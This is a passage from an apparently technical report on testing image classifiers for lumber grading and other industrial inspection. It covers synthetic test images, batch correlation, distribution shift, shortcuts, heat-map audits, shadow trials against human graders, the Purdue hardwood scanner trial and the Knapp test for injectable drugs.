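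The case for testing on synthetic images is much weaker. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real ones. This classifier was designed to show the worst case. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those with fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to have fewer on real ones. A synthetic test can therefore help a developer spot a poor model, but it can't set an upper limit on the miss rate in production.

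In the medical study *CytoDiff* (2025), some cell types had as few as 16 real images, so the researchers added synthetic images to the test sets. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images then scored higher than those trained on both real and synthetic images, which the researchers attribute partly to overlap between the test images and the synthetic training images.

A small test on real images avoids that problem but leaves a wide margin of error. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate images of printing defects on electric shavers, then tested their classifiers on 24 real images. The classifiers correctly distinguished fingerprints from smudges in all 16 relevant images. The researchers urge caution because the test was small. An error rate of up to 17% would still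 be plausible. These 16 images contained no good parts, so the result does not measure false rejects.

When the task included a third defect, one classifier's accuracy rose from 67% to 83% as the training set grew from 50 to 500 images per class, mostly by adding synthetic ones. The gain was only four more test images classified correctly, and the confidence intervals, 45% to 84% and 63% to 95%, overlap widely.

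Under ENIQ's guidance, developers may add simulated data to the training set if they disclose it, and should evaluate the final model on separate data. An inspection buyer could reasonably require the same disclosure and the use of real parts in the final test.

### Why parts from one batch count for less

All the sample sizes above assume that the parts are independent. Boards from one batch may share a species, a drying fault or a dirty lens, so a classifier that misses one defect in the batch is more likely to miss others. The formula given earlier for the variance of correlated scores also applies here. If each batch supplies *m* defective boards, and *ρ* is the correlation between misses within a batch, then

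effective number of boards = total number of boards / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A correlation of 0 means boards from the same batch are no more alike than boards from different batches. A correlation of 1 means the classifier either catches every defect in a batch or misses every one.

Suppose a mill tests 300 defective boards, 30 from each of ten batches, and the correlation within a batch is 0.1. The effective number is 300/3.9, or about 77. If the classifier misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent boards would give. Testing 300 boards from 100 batches, three from each, would raise the effective number to 250 and lower the limit to about 1.2%.

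The mill can't estimate the correlation from a test in which the classifier missed nothing. It could use the errors of an earlier version of the classifier or, more cautiously, count batches instead of boards. After ten batches without a miss, the classifier could still miss defects in as many as a quarter of future batches.

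## Checks on new batches, sites, materials and cameras

Sampling more batches helps only if they differ in the ways future batches will. A mill could test boards from 100 batches between May and August and still know little about how the classifier performs on the wet, dark boards it saws in January. A distribution shift is a difference between the parts or images used in testing and those found in production.

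### What changes after the test

| Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Species or supplier | Grain, colour and knot shape differ, and dark heartwood may resemble stain |
| Season and moisture | Wet wood looks darker, and ice reflects the lamps |
| Surface finish | A worn saw leaves marks that hide fine cracks or resemble them |
| Dirt | Mud looks like a defect, and a speck on the lens puts the same spot on every board |
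| Lamps, daylight and camera age | Images become darker or noisier, so scores move while the threshold stays put |
| Line speed | Motion blur erases narrow cracks |
| New defect types | The classifier has to give them one of its existing grades |

A random test split can't reveal any of these effects because it divides one collection of boards into two sets with the same suppliers, lamps and months. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy for that collection but no information about other conditions.

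When the test items come from the same source as the training items, a classifier that copes less well with change can even score higher. Wu and colleagues trained networks to recognise hardwoods and turned some of the training images grey, because they expected grain to be a more reliable clue than colour. All three networks scored 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points higher on image patches without this step. The test boards came from the same collection as the training boards, so relying on colour was safe. The test couldn't show whether the networks trained partly on grey images would have done better on other lumber.

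### Later batches and groups left out of training

The least demanding check uses later batches from the same line. The developer freezes the classifier and tests it on boards made over the following weeks. This covers ordinary variation between batches and some equipment wear, but misses any change that doesn't occur in those weeks.

A more demanding test, which requires no waiting, leaves a whole group out of training. With six suppliers, the developer trains on data from five, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until every supplier has been the test case. The developer then trains the classifier to be installed on all six, and the six test results suggest how it might perform with a seventh. The same design works for species, batches or products. In the gearbox experiment described earlier, this kind of test gave much lower scores than a random split.

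The number of groups limits what this check can show. If the classifier passes with all six suppliers, it could fail with up to 39% of other suppliers, by the same formula as for a test without misses. This figure assumes the six are a random sample of the suppliers the mill might use.

### Another site or camera

A test at another site is the strongest of these checks because so many things change at once. The best example from timber is *Image Based Identification of Ghanaian Timbers Using the XyloTron*, in which Ravindran, Ebanyenle and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort close-up images of end grain into 15 groups of commercial woods. They used 413 specimens from wood collections and kept all the images of each specimen on one side of the split between training and test images. The network identified 97% of the laboratory test images correctly.

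The researchers then tested the classifier at three field locations and a wood collection in Ghana. Several people used four devices to test 488 specimens, and accuracy fell to 72%. Some errors were mix-ups between woods with similar structure, but the structure of the wood did not clearly explain the errors on *Canarium*.

This is strong evidence that a laboratory score can be a very poor predictor of accuracy in the field, but it doesn't show why. The field specimens came from trees of varying maturity, and were imaged with different devices by different operators. An expert had also removed images of atypical wood from the laboratory data. A single accuracy figure for all four locations can't separate these effects.

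Published tests of a learned lumber grader across several mills seem to be rare. Wu and colleagues expect their hardwood results to transfer to other regions because a species' anatomy differs little between regions. They didn't test this, and the Ghanaian result is a good reason to do so.

A mill can narrow down the cause by running the same boards past the old camera and the new one. Any change in grade must then come from the imaging, apart from the small differences that occur whenever a board is photographed again. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of matched comparison a contrastive evaluation. If the test moves to another mill, the same panel should set the reference grades at both mills. Otherwise a difference between the mills' sorting rules will look like a failure of the classifier.

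### Benchmarks that change the lighting

Some recent public test sets apply the same idea to lighting. *M²AD*, introduced in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), has 120 images of each specimen, taken from several angles under ten lighting conditions. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images covering eight inspection tasks, including some with transparent and overlapping objects. The training images show only good products, and the test images may have lighting that doesn't appear in training. The publisher, MVTec, keeps the answers to part of the test private so developers can't tune their detectors on them.

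*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) lists AU-PRO scores for three detectors on the private part. AU-PRO runs from 0 to 100 and measures how fully a detector marks the defective areas while flagging few good pixels.

| Detector | Standard test | Mixed lighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| PatchCore | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| EfficientAD | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 37.1 | 34.0 |
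| INP-Former, six prototypes | 34.5 | 28.5 |

PatchCore and EfficientAD have nearly the same score on the standard test, but their scores differ by more than ten points under mixed lighting. A buyer who saw only the standard test results would have little reason to prefer either. Another detector, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its score under mixed lighting, according to *SuperAD* (2025).

Lighting doesn't explain every low score. INP-Former's ROC area for whole images was 0.997 on the older MVTec AD benchmark and 0.634 on MVTec AD 2, even though Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained it on the new products. It was 0.682 under regular lighting alone, so most of the drop probably comes from harder products and defects. Underexposure lowered the area by 0.040, and overexposure made little difference. These figures are rough because each product had only 4 to 12 good images per lighting condition.

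The table also shows that settings that work well on one benchmark may not be the best on another. INP-Former summarises the normal parts of each image as a few typical patterns, called prototypes. Its default of six prototypes works well on the older benchmarks, but one did better here.

### Degrading images on purpose

The easiest check is controlled degradation, in which the developer adds blur, noise or a change in brightness to ordinary test images and measures how quickly accuracy falls.

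Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, did this with 1,799 public images of six kinds of steel surface defect. They trained four networks, used 270 images for validation and kept another 270 for testing. The best network classified 268 of the test images correctly. They then applied blur, a brightness change and noise, each with a 70% chance of affecting any given image:

| Degradation | Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness change | Noise (standard deviation, where 1 is the full brightness range) | Accuracy |
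|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.26% |
| Mild | 0.6 | up to ±12% | 0.06 | 87.78% |
| Stronger | 1.2 | up to ±24% | 0.12 | 38.52% |
| Strongest | 1.8 | up to ±36% | 0.18 | 33.70% |

Mild degradation raised the number of errors from 2 to 33, and at the strongest level the network was right only about twice as often as random guessing. It is unclear whether blur, noise or brightness caused the errors, because about a third of the images had all three changed. Blur and noise are the more likely causes, since training had included small random brightness changes but no blur or noise.

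Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya trained each network only once, and another training run might produce a more or less sensitive network. The collection has no images of defect-free steel, so the study can't measure false rejects. Because the collection also has no record of production batches, the researchers treat even the 99.26% figure as evidence about this collection only.

A plant also needs to know whether its camera could produce images as bad as the test images. It can photograph a fixed target every shift for a few weeks, record the sharpness, brightness and noise, and simulate that range with some margin. It can change one property at a time to find which affects the classifier most, then change them together to see whether the effects compound. To isolate false rejects, the developer can alter only the images of good parts, as in one test in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026).

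Simulation covers only the changes someone thought to simulate. A dirty lens may blur one corner of the image and scatter light across the rest, which a uniform blur doesn't reproduce. The plant can test the effect of a dirty lens directly by smearing one.

### Images that a line can't discard

Vieira discarded 266 of the 640 images from the Brazilian mill because they were blurred or too bright, but a live line can't discard images. Suppose a classifier grades 86.2% of the remaining images correctly, as Vieira's neural network did, but only half of the discarded ones. Its accuracy on all 640 would be about 71%. If the mill instead sent every blurred or overly bright image to a person, people would have to grade 42% of all the images.

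A purpose-built scanner should produce far fewer unusable images than a webcam beside a window. But a longer board needs more images, so it is more likely to have at least one unusable image, just as it is more likely to have a false reject. If 1% of images are unusable and a board needs 15, about 14% of boards will have at least one unusable image.

The line therefore needs a rule for bad images. Software can measure sharpness and brightness before the classifier computes a score. If an image fails, the line can photograph the board again or divert it to a person, but it should never accept the board by default. Several failures in a row probably mean a broken lamp or a dirty lens, so the line should stop. The plant has to set the limits for these checks before the test and include every diverted board in the results.

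Leaving bad images out can also distort the error rates for particular defects. Wet or resinous patches may reflect the lamps, for example, so overexposed images could contain more of them than sharp images do. *ISP-AD*, a collection that includes real defects from a factory floor, argues that public data sets have a related problem, because most favour optimal imaging conditions and so make methods look more widely applicable than they are.

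### The worst group as well as the average

An average can hide a group on which the classifier fails. Wu and colleagues' best network identified 95% of all patches correctly but only 43% of hickory patches. With six prototypes, INP-Former's ROC area on MVTec AD 2 ranged from 0.775 for walnuts to 0.461 for wall plugs, which is no better than guessing.

Averages also depend on the mix of suppliers, as well as the mix of defects. Suppose one supplier provides 5% of a mill's defective boards, and the classifier misses 30% of those boards. That supplier adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the mill later buys everything from that supplier, the miss rate will be 30%. A separate limit on the miss rate for each supplier, species and season would expose the problem before the mill changes its supply.

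Results from small groups need some caution, because the worst of many results is partly bad luck. Suppose the true miss rate is 2% for each of ten suppliers, and the mill tests 50 defective boards from each. There is a 56% chance that the classifier will miss three or more boards from at least one supplier, an apparent miss rate of 6% or higher. The mill should retest a suspicious group with fresh boards before it blames the classifier or the supplier.

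### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers with the same test score can behave very differently under new conditions, even if their training differed only in the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. A network can learn any of several ways to get the right answers on such data, and which one it learns depends on random choices in training.

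Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network to classify photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images was almost useless for predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

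A change of camera had a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights in the final stage of training. The networks' results varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera type could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

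Later work found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on familiar recordings but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. Part of this could reflect harder material, since a test with more errors leaves more room for differences. The study compared easy and hard recordings from the familiar source and concluded that the rise in errors came partly from difficulty but mostly from the change of source.

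*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons between medical imaging models. It adds variation between seeds to the usual sampling error, so more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

A mill therefore can't assume that a retrained classifier will perform as well as the previous version did on new suppliers or cameras. If several versions have equal test scores, the mill can compare their lowest scores on the groups left out of training and choose the version whose lowest score is highest. It can then confirm the choice on a group that wasn't used to make it.

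### Shortcuts

One reason for such differences is that networks may rely on shortcuts, which are clues that go with the correct grade in the training data but have no necessary connection with it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph. On a random test split, a classifier that used the ink would therefore have scored better than one that correctly ignored it.

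A sawmill could create the same problem if its graders chalk the boards before the camera photographs them. The mill can check this directly by wiping the chalk off some boards and adding it to others, without changing the wood. If the classifier's grades change, it has been using the chalk.

Removing a clue from the data is less conclusive. Wu and colleagues retrained their networks without the maple boards, which had most of the processing stains. The best network's patch accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 95.2% before, so the stains may have mattered little. But leaving out two similar species also made the task easier, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy.

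A change of background can also affect performance. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with the same products and defects but random textures behind them. Performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed. The detectors may have learned a shortcut, or, having been trained on plain backgrounds, they may have flagged the unfamiliar texture as a defect. In either case, a plant that changes its conveyor belt should repeat the test.

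### Why heat maps need an audit

Suppliers sometimes offer heat maps as proof that a classifier has learned the right thing. A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the decision most. Colour over a knot does not prove that the classifier rejected the board because of the knot.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested this assumption on maps of faulty chips on semiconductor wafers. They split the data by production lot and trained several networks to recognise nine classes. Two of the networks had the same balanced accuracy, 0.901, but their heat maps rarely highlighted the same area. Each network's heat map had a bright patch in nearly the same place on almost every wafer, and for both networks the heat barely correlated with the faulty chips (0.037 and 0.015).

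Either the networks' decisions did not depend on the faults or the heat maps were misleading. To test this, Jia and colleagues erased pixels in order, starting with those the map rated most important, and plotted the fall in the network's score for its chosen class. The area under this curve is small if the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter. The usual heat maps gave areas of 0.486 and 0.544 for the two networks. A slower method, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the effect, gave 0.091 and 0.130. The decisions did depend on particular pixels, but the usual heat maps mostly failed to highlight them.

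A weakness of the audit is that its result applies only to the classifier, heat-map method, type of image and way of removing pixels that the auditor used. A third network, with a different kind of heat map, had the best result of the standard maps when the researchers erased pixels (0.221). When they blurred the pixels instead, it did worse than both of the others (0.693, compared with 0.559 and 0.681). On photographs from MVTec AD, the slower method also lost its advantage for most networks.

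A mill can run a simpler test without a heat map. It uses clear grain to cover the knots that caused rejection in one set of images and equal areas of clear wood in another. Covering the knots should usually change the grade, while covering clear wood should not. The edits can leave traces, so if the grade changes in the second set, the cause may be poor editing or a poor classifier.

### Writing the tested range into the claim

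The earlier claim for the Brazilian mill specified the line, the species, the board size and the threshold. These checks let the mill add the conditions under which the error limits hold, as in this example with invented figures:

| Condition | Tested range | Action outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Four named suppliers, March to October | Grade by hand until a new test passes |
| Moisture | 10% to 18% | Dry again or grade by hand |
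| Surface | Rough-sawn | Test again before grading planed boards |
| Imaging | Named camera, brightness within 15% of its set value | Stop and service |
| Line speed | Up to 60 metres a minute | Slow the line |
| Image quality | Sharpness above a fixed limit, with 3% of boards diverted in the test | Send the board to a person |
| Worst supplier | Miss rate no higher than 4% | Grade that supplier's boards by hand |

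Rules for strength-grading machines similarly limit a machine's settings to timber from named regions. Each condition needs a measurement on the line, since a moisture limit, for example, works only if someone measures moisture. Detecting changes outside the listed conditions is a separate task that continues after release.

Testing each condition separately doesn't cover every combination. A classifier might work in dim light at normal speed and in bright light at full speed, but fail at full speed in dim light. The mill should test the combinations it expects to meet, especially those with several conditions near their limits. New defect types are harder to cover, because a test can't include a defect that nobody has seen. The claim should list the defects that were tested, and a person should check for all others.

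## A trial in the plant against the existing inspection

A classifier with a well-measured error rate may still be worse than the people it would replace. A mill can find out with a shadow trial, in which the classifier grades live production while the existing inspectors still make the decisions. The classifier's mistakes never reach a customer, and it grades the same boards as the inspectors.

### Running a shadow trial

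1. Freeze the classifier, its decision threshold and the rule for unusable images. If someone adjusts any of these halfway through, the earlier boards no longer count.
2. Write down the pass criteria and the number of boards and batches before anyone sees a result.
3. Let the line graders work as usual. The software records the classifier's grade for each board but hides it from them.
4. Match the two records board by board. One skipped board can shift every later pair, so the mill should send a few numbered boards down the line as a check.
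5. Give a panel the boards on which the two methods disagree, mixed with a random sample of those on which they agree. The panel should not know either grade.
6. Compare the paired results, with misses and false rejects kept separate.

Each board has to be in the same state for both inspections, because trimming or planing it in between can change the correct grade. Graders may take more care when they know someone is comparing them with a machine. The mill can check for this by comparing their reject rate during the trial with the rate in the weeks before.

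### Analysing the pairs

Suppose 2,000 boards go through a trial in which each method accepts or rejects. The panel judges every board that either method rejected, and 300 of the 1,700 that both accepted:

| Decision | Boards | Judged | Defective | Good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both reject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the classifier rejects | 120 | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| Only the graders reject | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
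| Both accept | 1,700 | 300 | 6 | 294 |

The classifier caught 50 defective boards that the graders missed, and missed 20 that they caught. McNemar's test, described earlier, gives p below 0.001, so the classifier very probably misses fewer defects than the graders. It also rejected 70 good boards that the graders accepted, while they rejected 60 that it accepted. That difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.4).

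A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because a small trial can produce one even when the classifier is much worse. A non-inferiority test deals with this. Before the trial, the mill chooses a margin, which is the largest amount by which the classifier may be worse. If *b* is the number of good boards that only the classifier rejects, *c* the number that only the graders reject and *n* the number of boards, then with 95% confidence the classifier's extra false rejects are at most

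(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

as a share of all boards. Here the limit is 0.5% + 0.9%, or 1.4%. If the mill had set a margin of two extra false rejects per 100 boards, the classifier would pass. A trial of 200 boards with the same proportions would give a limit of 3.5% and fail. The formula assumes independent boards, so a trial with few batches needs the correction for batches given earlier.

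### Checking only the disagreements

Leaving out the 1,700 boards that both methods accepted would understate both miss rates, even though most of those boards are good. Of the 300 sampled from that group, 6 were defective, which suggests about 34 in the whole group. Without those 34, the panel would know of 170 defective boards, of which the classifier missed 20, or 12%, and the graders missed 29%. Including them raises the classifier's miss rate to 54 out of 204, or 26%, and the graders' to 41%.

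The classifier still misses 30 fewer boards than the graders do, so checking only the disagreements is enough to rank the two methods, but it makes both look better than they are. The effect on overall accuracy is much smaller, with the classifier's falling from 95.5% to 93.8%, so a mill that looks only at accuracy could easily overlook it. The sample of agreements also has to be fairly large. If 6 of 300 sampled boards are defective, the classifier's miss rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 38%.

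### The Purdue hardwood trial

*Validation of automated hardwood lumber grading system* (Gazo, Wells and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of an automatic grader on far more lumber than earlier studies had used. In 2017 the Purdue University team installed a Microtec Goldeneye 300 scanner in a medium-sized sawmill in the US Midwest. It scanned boards with colour cameras, lasers and X-rays at about 300 metres a minute. Purdue's own software, GradeView, then applied the NHLA grading rules to the scanner's map of defects.

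The scanner found defects largely by comparing sensor readings with thresholds engineers had calibrated for each species. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to test an automatic grader than about how well a modern neural network would do.

The researchers scanned 9,454 boards of nine species over three months. The boards came from about 100 packages that trained graders had already graded for sale. For each species, the researchers aimed for similar numbers of boards from three groups of grades: Selects and Better, No. 1 Common and No. 2 Common. They counted the scanner's grade as correct if it matched the original grade. If it didn't, they scanned the board again, inspected it in detail with a trained grader, and recorded the reason for the difference.

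The scanner graded 92.22% of the lumber correctly by volume (its on-grade accuracy). The value it assigned to the lumber was about 99.5% of the true value (its on-value accuracy). An on-value accuracy above 100% would mean that the scanner overvalued the lumber.

| Species | On grade | On value, all grades | On value, Selects and Better | On value, No. 1 Common | On value, No. 2 Common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
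| Ash | 89.41% | 99.31% | 98.79% | 103.02% | 102.81% |
| Basswood | 93.63% | 98.77% | 97.54% | 100.25% | 111.90% |
| Cherry | 92.74% | 100.03% | 98.33% | 99.76% | 107.84% |
| Hard maple | 91.33% | 97.64% | 98.77% | 103.38% | 108.65% |
| Hickory | 91.90% | 100.83% | 96.57% | 99.33% | 102.41% |
| Red oak | 89.34% | 100.44% | 98.83% | 98.74% | 102.39% |
| Soft maple | 92.95% | 100.00% | 96.77% | 101.62% | 102.61% |
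| White oak | 94.32% | 99.37% | 100.41% | 100.55% | 101.83% |
| Yellow poplar | 94.45% | 100.32% | 98.08% | 99.99% | 104.16% |

The value figures are approximate. For hard maple and white oak, the figure for all grades is lower than the figure for any single grade, which is impossible for an ordinary weighted average. Gazo and colleagues averaged the grade figures over packages, which may explain this discrepancy. The paper also breaks down on-grade accuracy by species and grade, but the rows for four species appear to be in the wrong order. For example, weighting the row labelled soft maple by volume gives exactly the overall figure for red oak.

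*Defect detection performance of automated hardwood lumber grading system* (Wells, Gazo and colleagues, 2018) traced the cause of each of the scanner's 725 wrong grades. On 335 boards the scanner missed all or part of a real defect, most often a large knot the same colour as the wood around it. On 192 boards it reported a defect that wasn't there, such as a knot where the grain only swirled. The other 198 errors were caused by iron stain, which forms when wet lumber touches iron or steel and can hide real defects or produce false ones.

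### Errors that cancel in the value

Gazo and colleagues judged the scanner against the hardwood trade's limits for a shipment, which require at least 80% of the footage to be on grade and the value to be within 4%. The limits come from the Sales Code in NHLA's *Rules for the Measurement & Inspection of Hardwood & Cypress* (2023), which binds a buyer and seller only if they adopt it in their contract. If they dispute a shipment, an inspector regrades it. If less than 80% of the footage meets the order, the seller must take the shipment back and refund any freight the buyer paid. If at least 80% does, and the lumber is worth no more than 4% less than the invoice, the buyer pays the full invoice and the cost of the inspection.

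The limits determine who pays and are not a quality target. According to NHLA, a seller who deliberately ships some off-grade lumber to take advantage of them breaches good faith.

Upgrade and downgrade errors can cancel each other in the value figure. Suppose a load contains 500 boards worth $10 each and 500 worth $6 each. If a grader puts 100 of the better boards in the lower grade and 100 of the poorer ones in the higher grade, the load's total value is still $8,000. The grader scores 100% on value and 80% on grade, which passes both limits even though 200 boards are in the wrong grade.

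Something similar happened in the Purdue trial. The scanner undervalued Selects and Better in eight of the nine species and overvalued No. 2 Common in all nine. Some of this is unavoidable, since errors on the best boards can only lower the grade, and errors on the poorest boards in the trial mostly raised it. But in four species the error for No. 2 Common was more than 4%: basswood, hard maple, cherry and yellow poplar. (Yellow poplar is just inside the limit if the difference is taken as a share of the invoice, as the Sales Code does.)

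Gazo and colleagues say these figures slightly exceeded the margin, but the basswood figure is almost three times the margin. They attribute this partly to the small samples of basswood and cherry. Small samples make a figure less certain but don't explain why the error went in the same direction for every species.

The effect would mainly be on a mill's sales of No. 1 Common, because most upgraded No. 2 boards would be sold as that grade. The published tables can't show how many wrongly graded boards a buyer of No. 1 Common would get, because they group boards by their original package and not by the grade the scanner assigned. That number also depends on the mix of grades, and a mill that produces a larger share of No. 2 Common than the trial used would have more boards that could be upgraded by mistake.

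### How well the Purdue design holds up

The main weakness is that the researchers assumed a grade was correct whenever the original grader and the scanner agreed. They thought re-inspecting every board was impractical and believed that the two rarely made the same mistake. Lycken's thesis gives some support to this belief, because it found that automatic systems make different mistakes from manual graders. But Wells and colleagues note that people also struggle with severe iron stain and, at production speed, with the smallest knots, so the grader and the scanner could well make the same mistakes on those boards.

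The paper's figures for human accuracy make the assumption harder to accept. Gazo and colleagues cite studies in which human graders were right 48% to 75% of the time. Suppose the original graders here were right as often, their errors were independent of the scanner's, and two wrong grades always matched. The scanner's apparent error rate of 7.8% would then include only its errors on boards that people had graded correctly. Its true accuracy would be between about 84% (if people were right 48% of the time) and 90% (if they were right 75%).

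There was a partial check. For two days NHLA's chief inspector attended, and the team re-inspected every board, including those on which the two grades agreed:

| Species | Boards re-inspected | On grade, re-inspected boards | On grade, whole trial | On value, re-inspected boards | On value, whole trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red oak | 282 | 91.11% | 89.34% | 99.48% | 100.44% |
| White oak | 368 | 95.83% | 94.32% | 99.87% | 99.37% |
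| Ash | 208 | 86.68% | 89.41% | 96.03% | 99.31% |

If shared errors were common, the re-inspected boards should have scored clearly lower. Only ash did, and with 208 boards a gap of 2.7 percentage points could be chance. But ash has a plausible source of shared errors, because early rot in ash looks much like the tree's normal brown heartwood. Of the 29 boards that the scanner misgraded because of rot, 24 were ash.

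This is moderately reassuring for the three species, but the re-inspected boards came from particular packages, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The paper doesn't report how many agreed grades the inspector overturned, which would be much better evidence. The other six species had no such check.

The scanner's settings may also have changed during the trial. Gazo and colleagues adjusted them for white oak with severe iron stain, but did not say whether they did so before the count began. The scanner misgraded 123 of 1,098 white oak boards (11.2%), but only 5.7% of the white oak volume was off grade. Either the misgraded boards were about half the average size, or the accuracy figure may include some boards regraded after the adjustment. The researchers also left out black walnut because they could not calibrate the scanner well enough for it, so the average covers only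 species for which calibration worked.

The paper also doesn't describe any blinding, so the person settling a disagreement may have known which grade came from the scanner. The researchers had a stake in the result, because they had written the grading software and Purdue University had announced a partnership to combine it with Microtec's scanner. Microtec contributed equipment and staff, and one of its engineers co-wrote the study of the scanner's errors. The figures may still be right, but a mill running its own trial should have disagreements settled by someone with no interest in the sale.

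The scanner stood apart from the production line and graded dry, finished packages, so this was not quite a shadow trial. The boards were rough and at most 12 feet long. Microtec also sells a version that carries boards sideways on chains, which is easier to fit into existing lines. Wells and colleagues only simulated that version, and estimated that the areas hidden by the chains would change the grade of about 0.2% of boards.

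### How accurate human graders are

The 92% accuracy can't be compared directly with the 48% to 75% for people, because the figures measure different things. The 48% comes from the study of 89 red oak boards described earlier, which Gazo and colleagues cite in its journal version, *Automated hardwood lumber grading utilizing a multiple sensor machine vision technology* (Kline, Surak and Araman, 2003). Checking grades against that study's hand-drawn defect maps is a much stricter test than assuming that two matching grades are correct.

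The two trials also covered different grades. Of the line graders' 46 errors, 11 were No. 3B Common boards that they had graded as No. 3A. The graders never used No. 3B, and many mills combine the two grades. If those 11 boards counted as correct, the graders' accuracy would rise from 48% to 61%. The Purdue trial included no No. 3 packages, so its scanner rarely had to separate No. 3A from No. 3B.

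Another of the cited studies, *Lumber defect detection abilities of furniture rough mill employees* (Huber, McMillin and McKinney, 1985), tested how well six people at three furniture plants could find and identify defects on boards, not how well they graded lumber. They scored about 68% of a perfect result. The 75% therefore probably comes from the third source, a 1998 review by Pham and Alcock. *Recent Advances In Intelligent Inspection Of Wood Boards*, another paper they published that year, puts the accuracy of people inspecting wood sheets at around 60%.

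Studies that test people and machines on the same boards are more useful. In the red oak study, the scanner graded 63% of boards correctly, compared with the line graders' 48%. This result is less certain than it looks because Kline and colleagues report only the totals, 56 boards against 43, and not how many boards only one method got right. If the scanner was right on every board that the graders got right, the p-value for the difference would be below 0.001. If the sets of correctly graded boards overlapped as little as the totals allow, it would be about 0.18.

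The machine also did better in Lycken's Swedish test (*Comparison between automatic and manual quality grading of sawn softwood*, 2006). It matched the panel's grade on 52% to 75% of boards, compared with 31% to 61% for the manual graders. The difference in value was less consistent. The machine achieved 91% to 98% of the possible value, while manual graders achieved 83% on the thinner boards and over 92% on planks, so replacing them on planks might gain a mill very little.

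Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is better. In *Hardwood lumber scanning tests to determine NHLA lumber grades* (Araman, Lee and colleagues, 2011), a machine scanned 176 boards and graded 17% of them higher than people had and 43% lower. The main cause was stain, which the machine sometimes mistook for a defect. A mill would therefore have been wrong to treat every lower grade as a defect the machine had caught.

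### The Knapp test for injectable drugs

Makers of injectable drugs compare people and machines in a different way. They inspect filled syringes and vials for particles of glass, metal or fibre, and have to show that an automatic machine detects known faults at least as well as people do. La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how a LEO Pharma plant in France used the most common method, the Knapp test:

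1. The plant assembles a test kit in which 10% of the units contain a known kind of particle, in various sizes, and 90% are good.
2. Five inspectors each inspect the whole kit ten times, which gives 50 decisions for every unit.
3. The plant calculates how often people reject each unit. Units that they reject at least 70% of the time form the reject zone.
4. The machine inspects the kit repeatedly. It passes if its average detection rate for the units in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors' average.

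The number of passes through the machine depends on the size of the reject zone. For a detection rate of 88%, published tables give 12 passes with 80 units and 31 passes with 30 units. As with the aircraft cracks described earlier, though, repeated passes are no substitute for more test units.

The test treats detection as a probability, which suits human inspection because the same person may catch a fault on one pass and miss it on the next. It also avoids the shared-error problem for the defects in the kit, because the plant knows which units contain particles. But the result doesn't count false rejects or units that people usually miss, so a machine can pass without finding any of those units. The result is also an average, so a machine can pass even if it misses some of the counted units every time. If people detect each of 20 units 88% of the time, a machine that always finds 18 and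 never finds the other two scores 90% and passes.

Staff at the LEO Pharma plant also reviewed the images behind the machine's rejections. The product contains harmless bubbles, and they found that the machine could reject a faulty unit because of a bubble instead of the particle. Such a rejection counts as a detection but doesn't show whether the machine can detect the particle. The first tests left about 4,000 image sequences to check, so staff looked for a way to justify fewer passes.

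A sawmill could use the test-kit method by sending boards with known defects down the line several times, mixed with ordinary production so that the graders don't recognise them. Like the catalogues of sample parts described earlier, these boards would cover rare defects but couldn't replace a trial on current production.

### What has changed since 2018

Scanners have changed more than the published evidence about them. By the time of the Purdue papers, Microtec was already fitting near-infrared lasers and more precise cameras, which Wells and colleagues expected to improve the detection of pale knots. Many hardwood mills now also use learned models. Spessert says the Sales Code's limits allow for human mistakes, and warns that someone can deliberately set an AI system to grade by a standard other than the NHLA rules. A trial should therefore compare the scanner's grades with both the written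 rules and the mill's usual practice.

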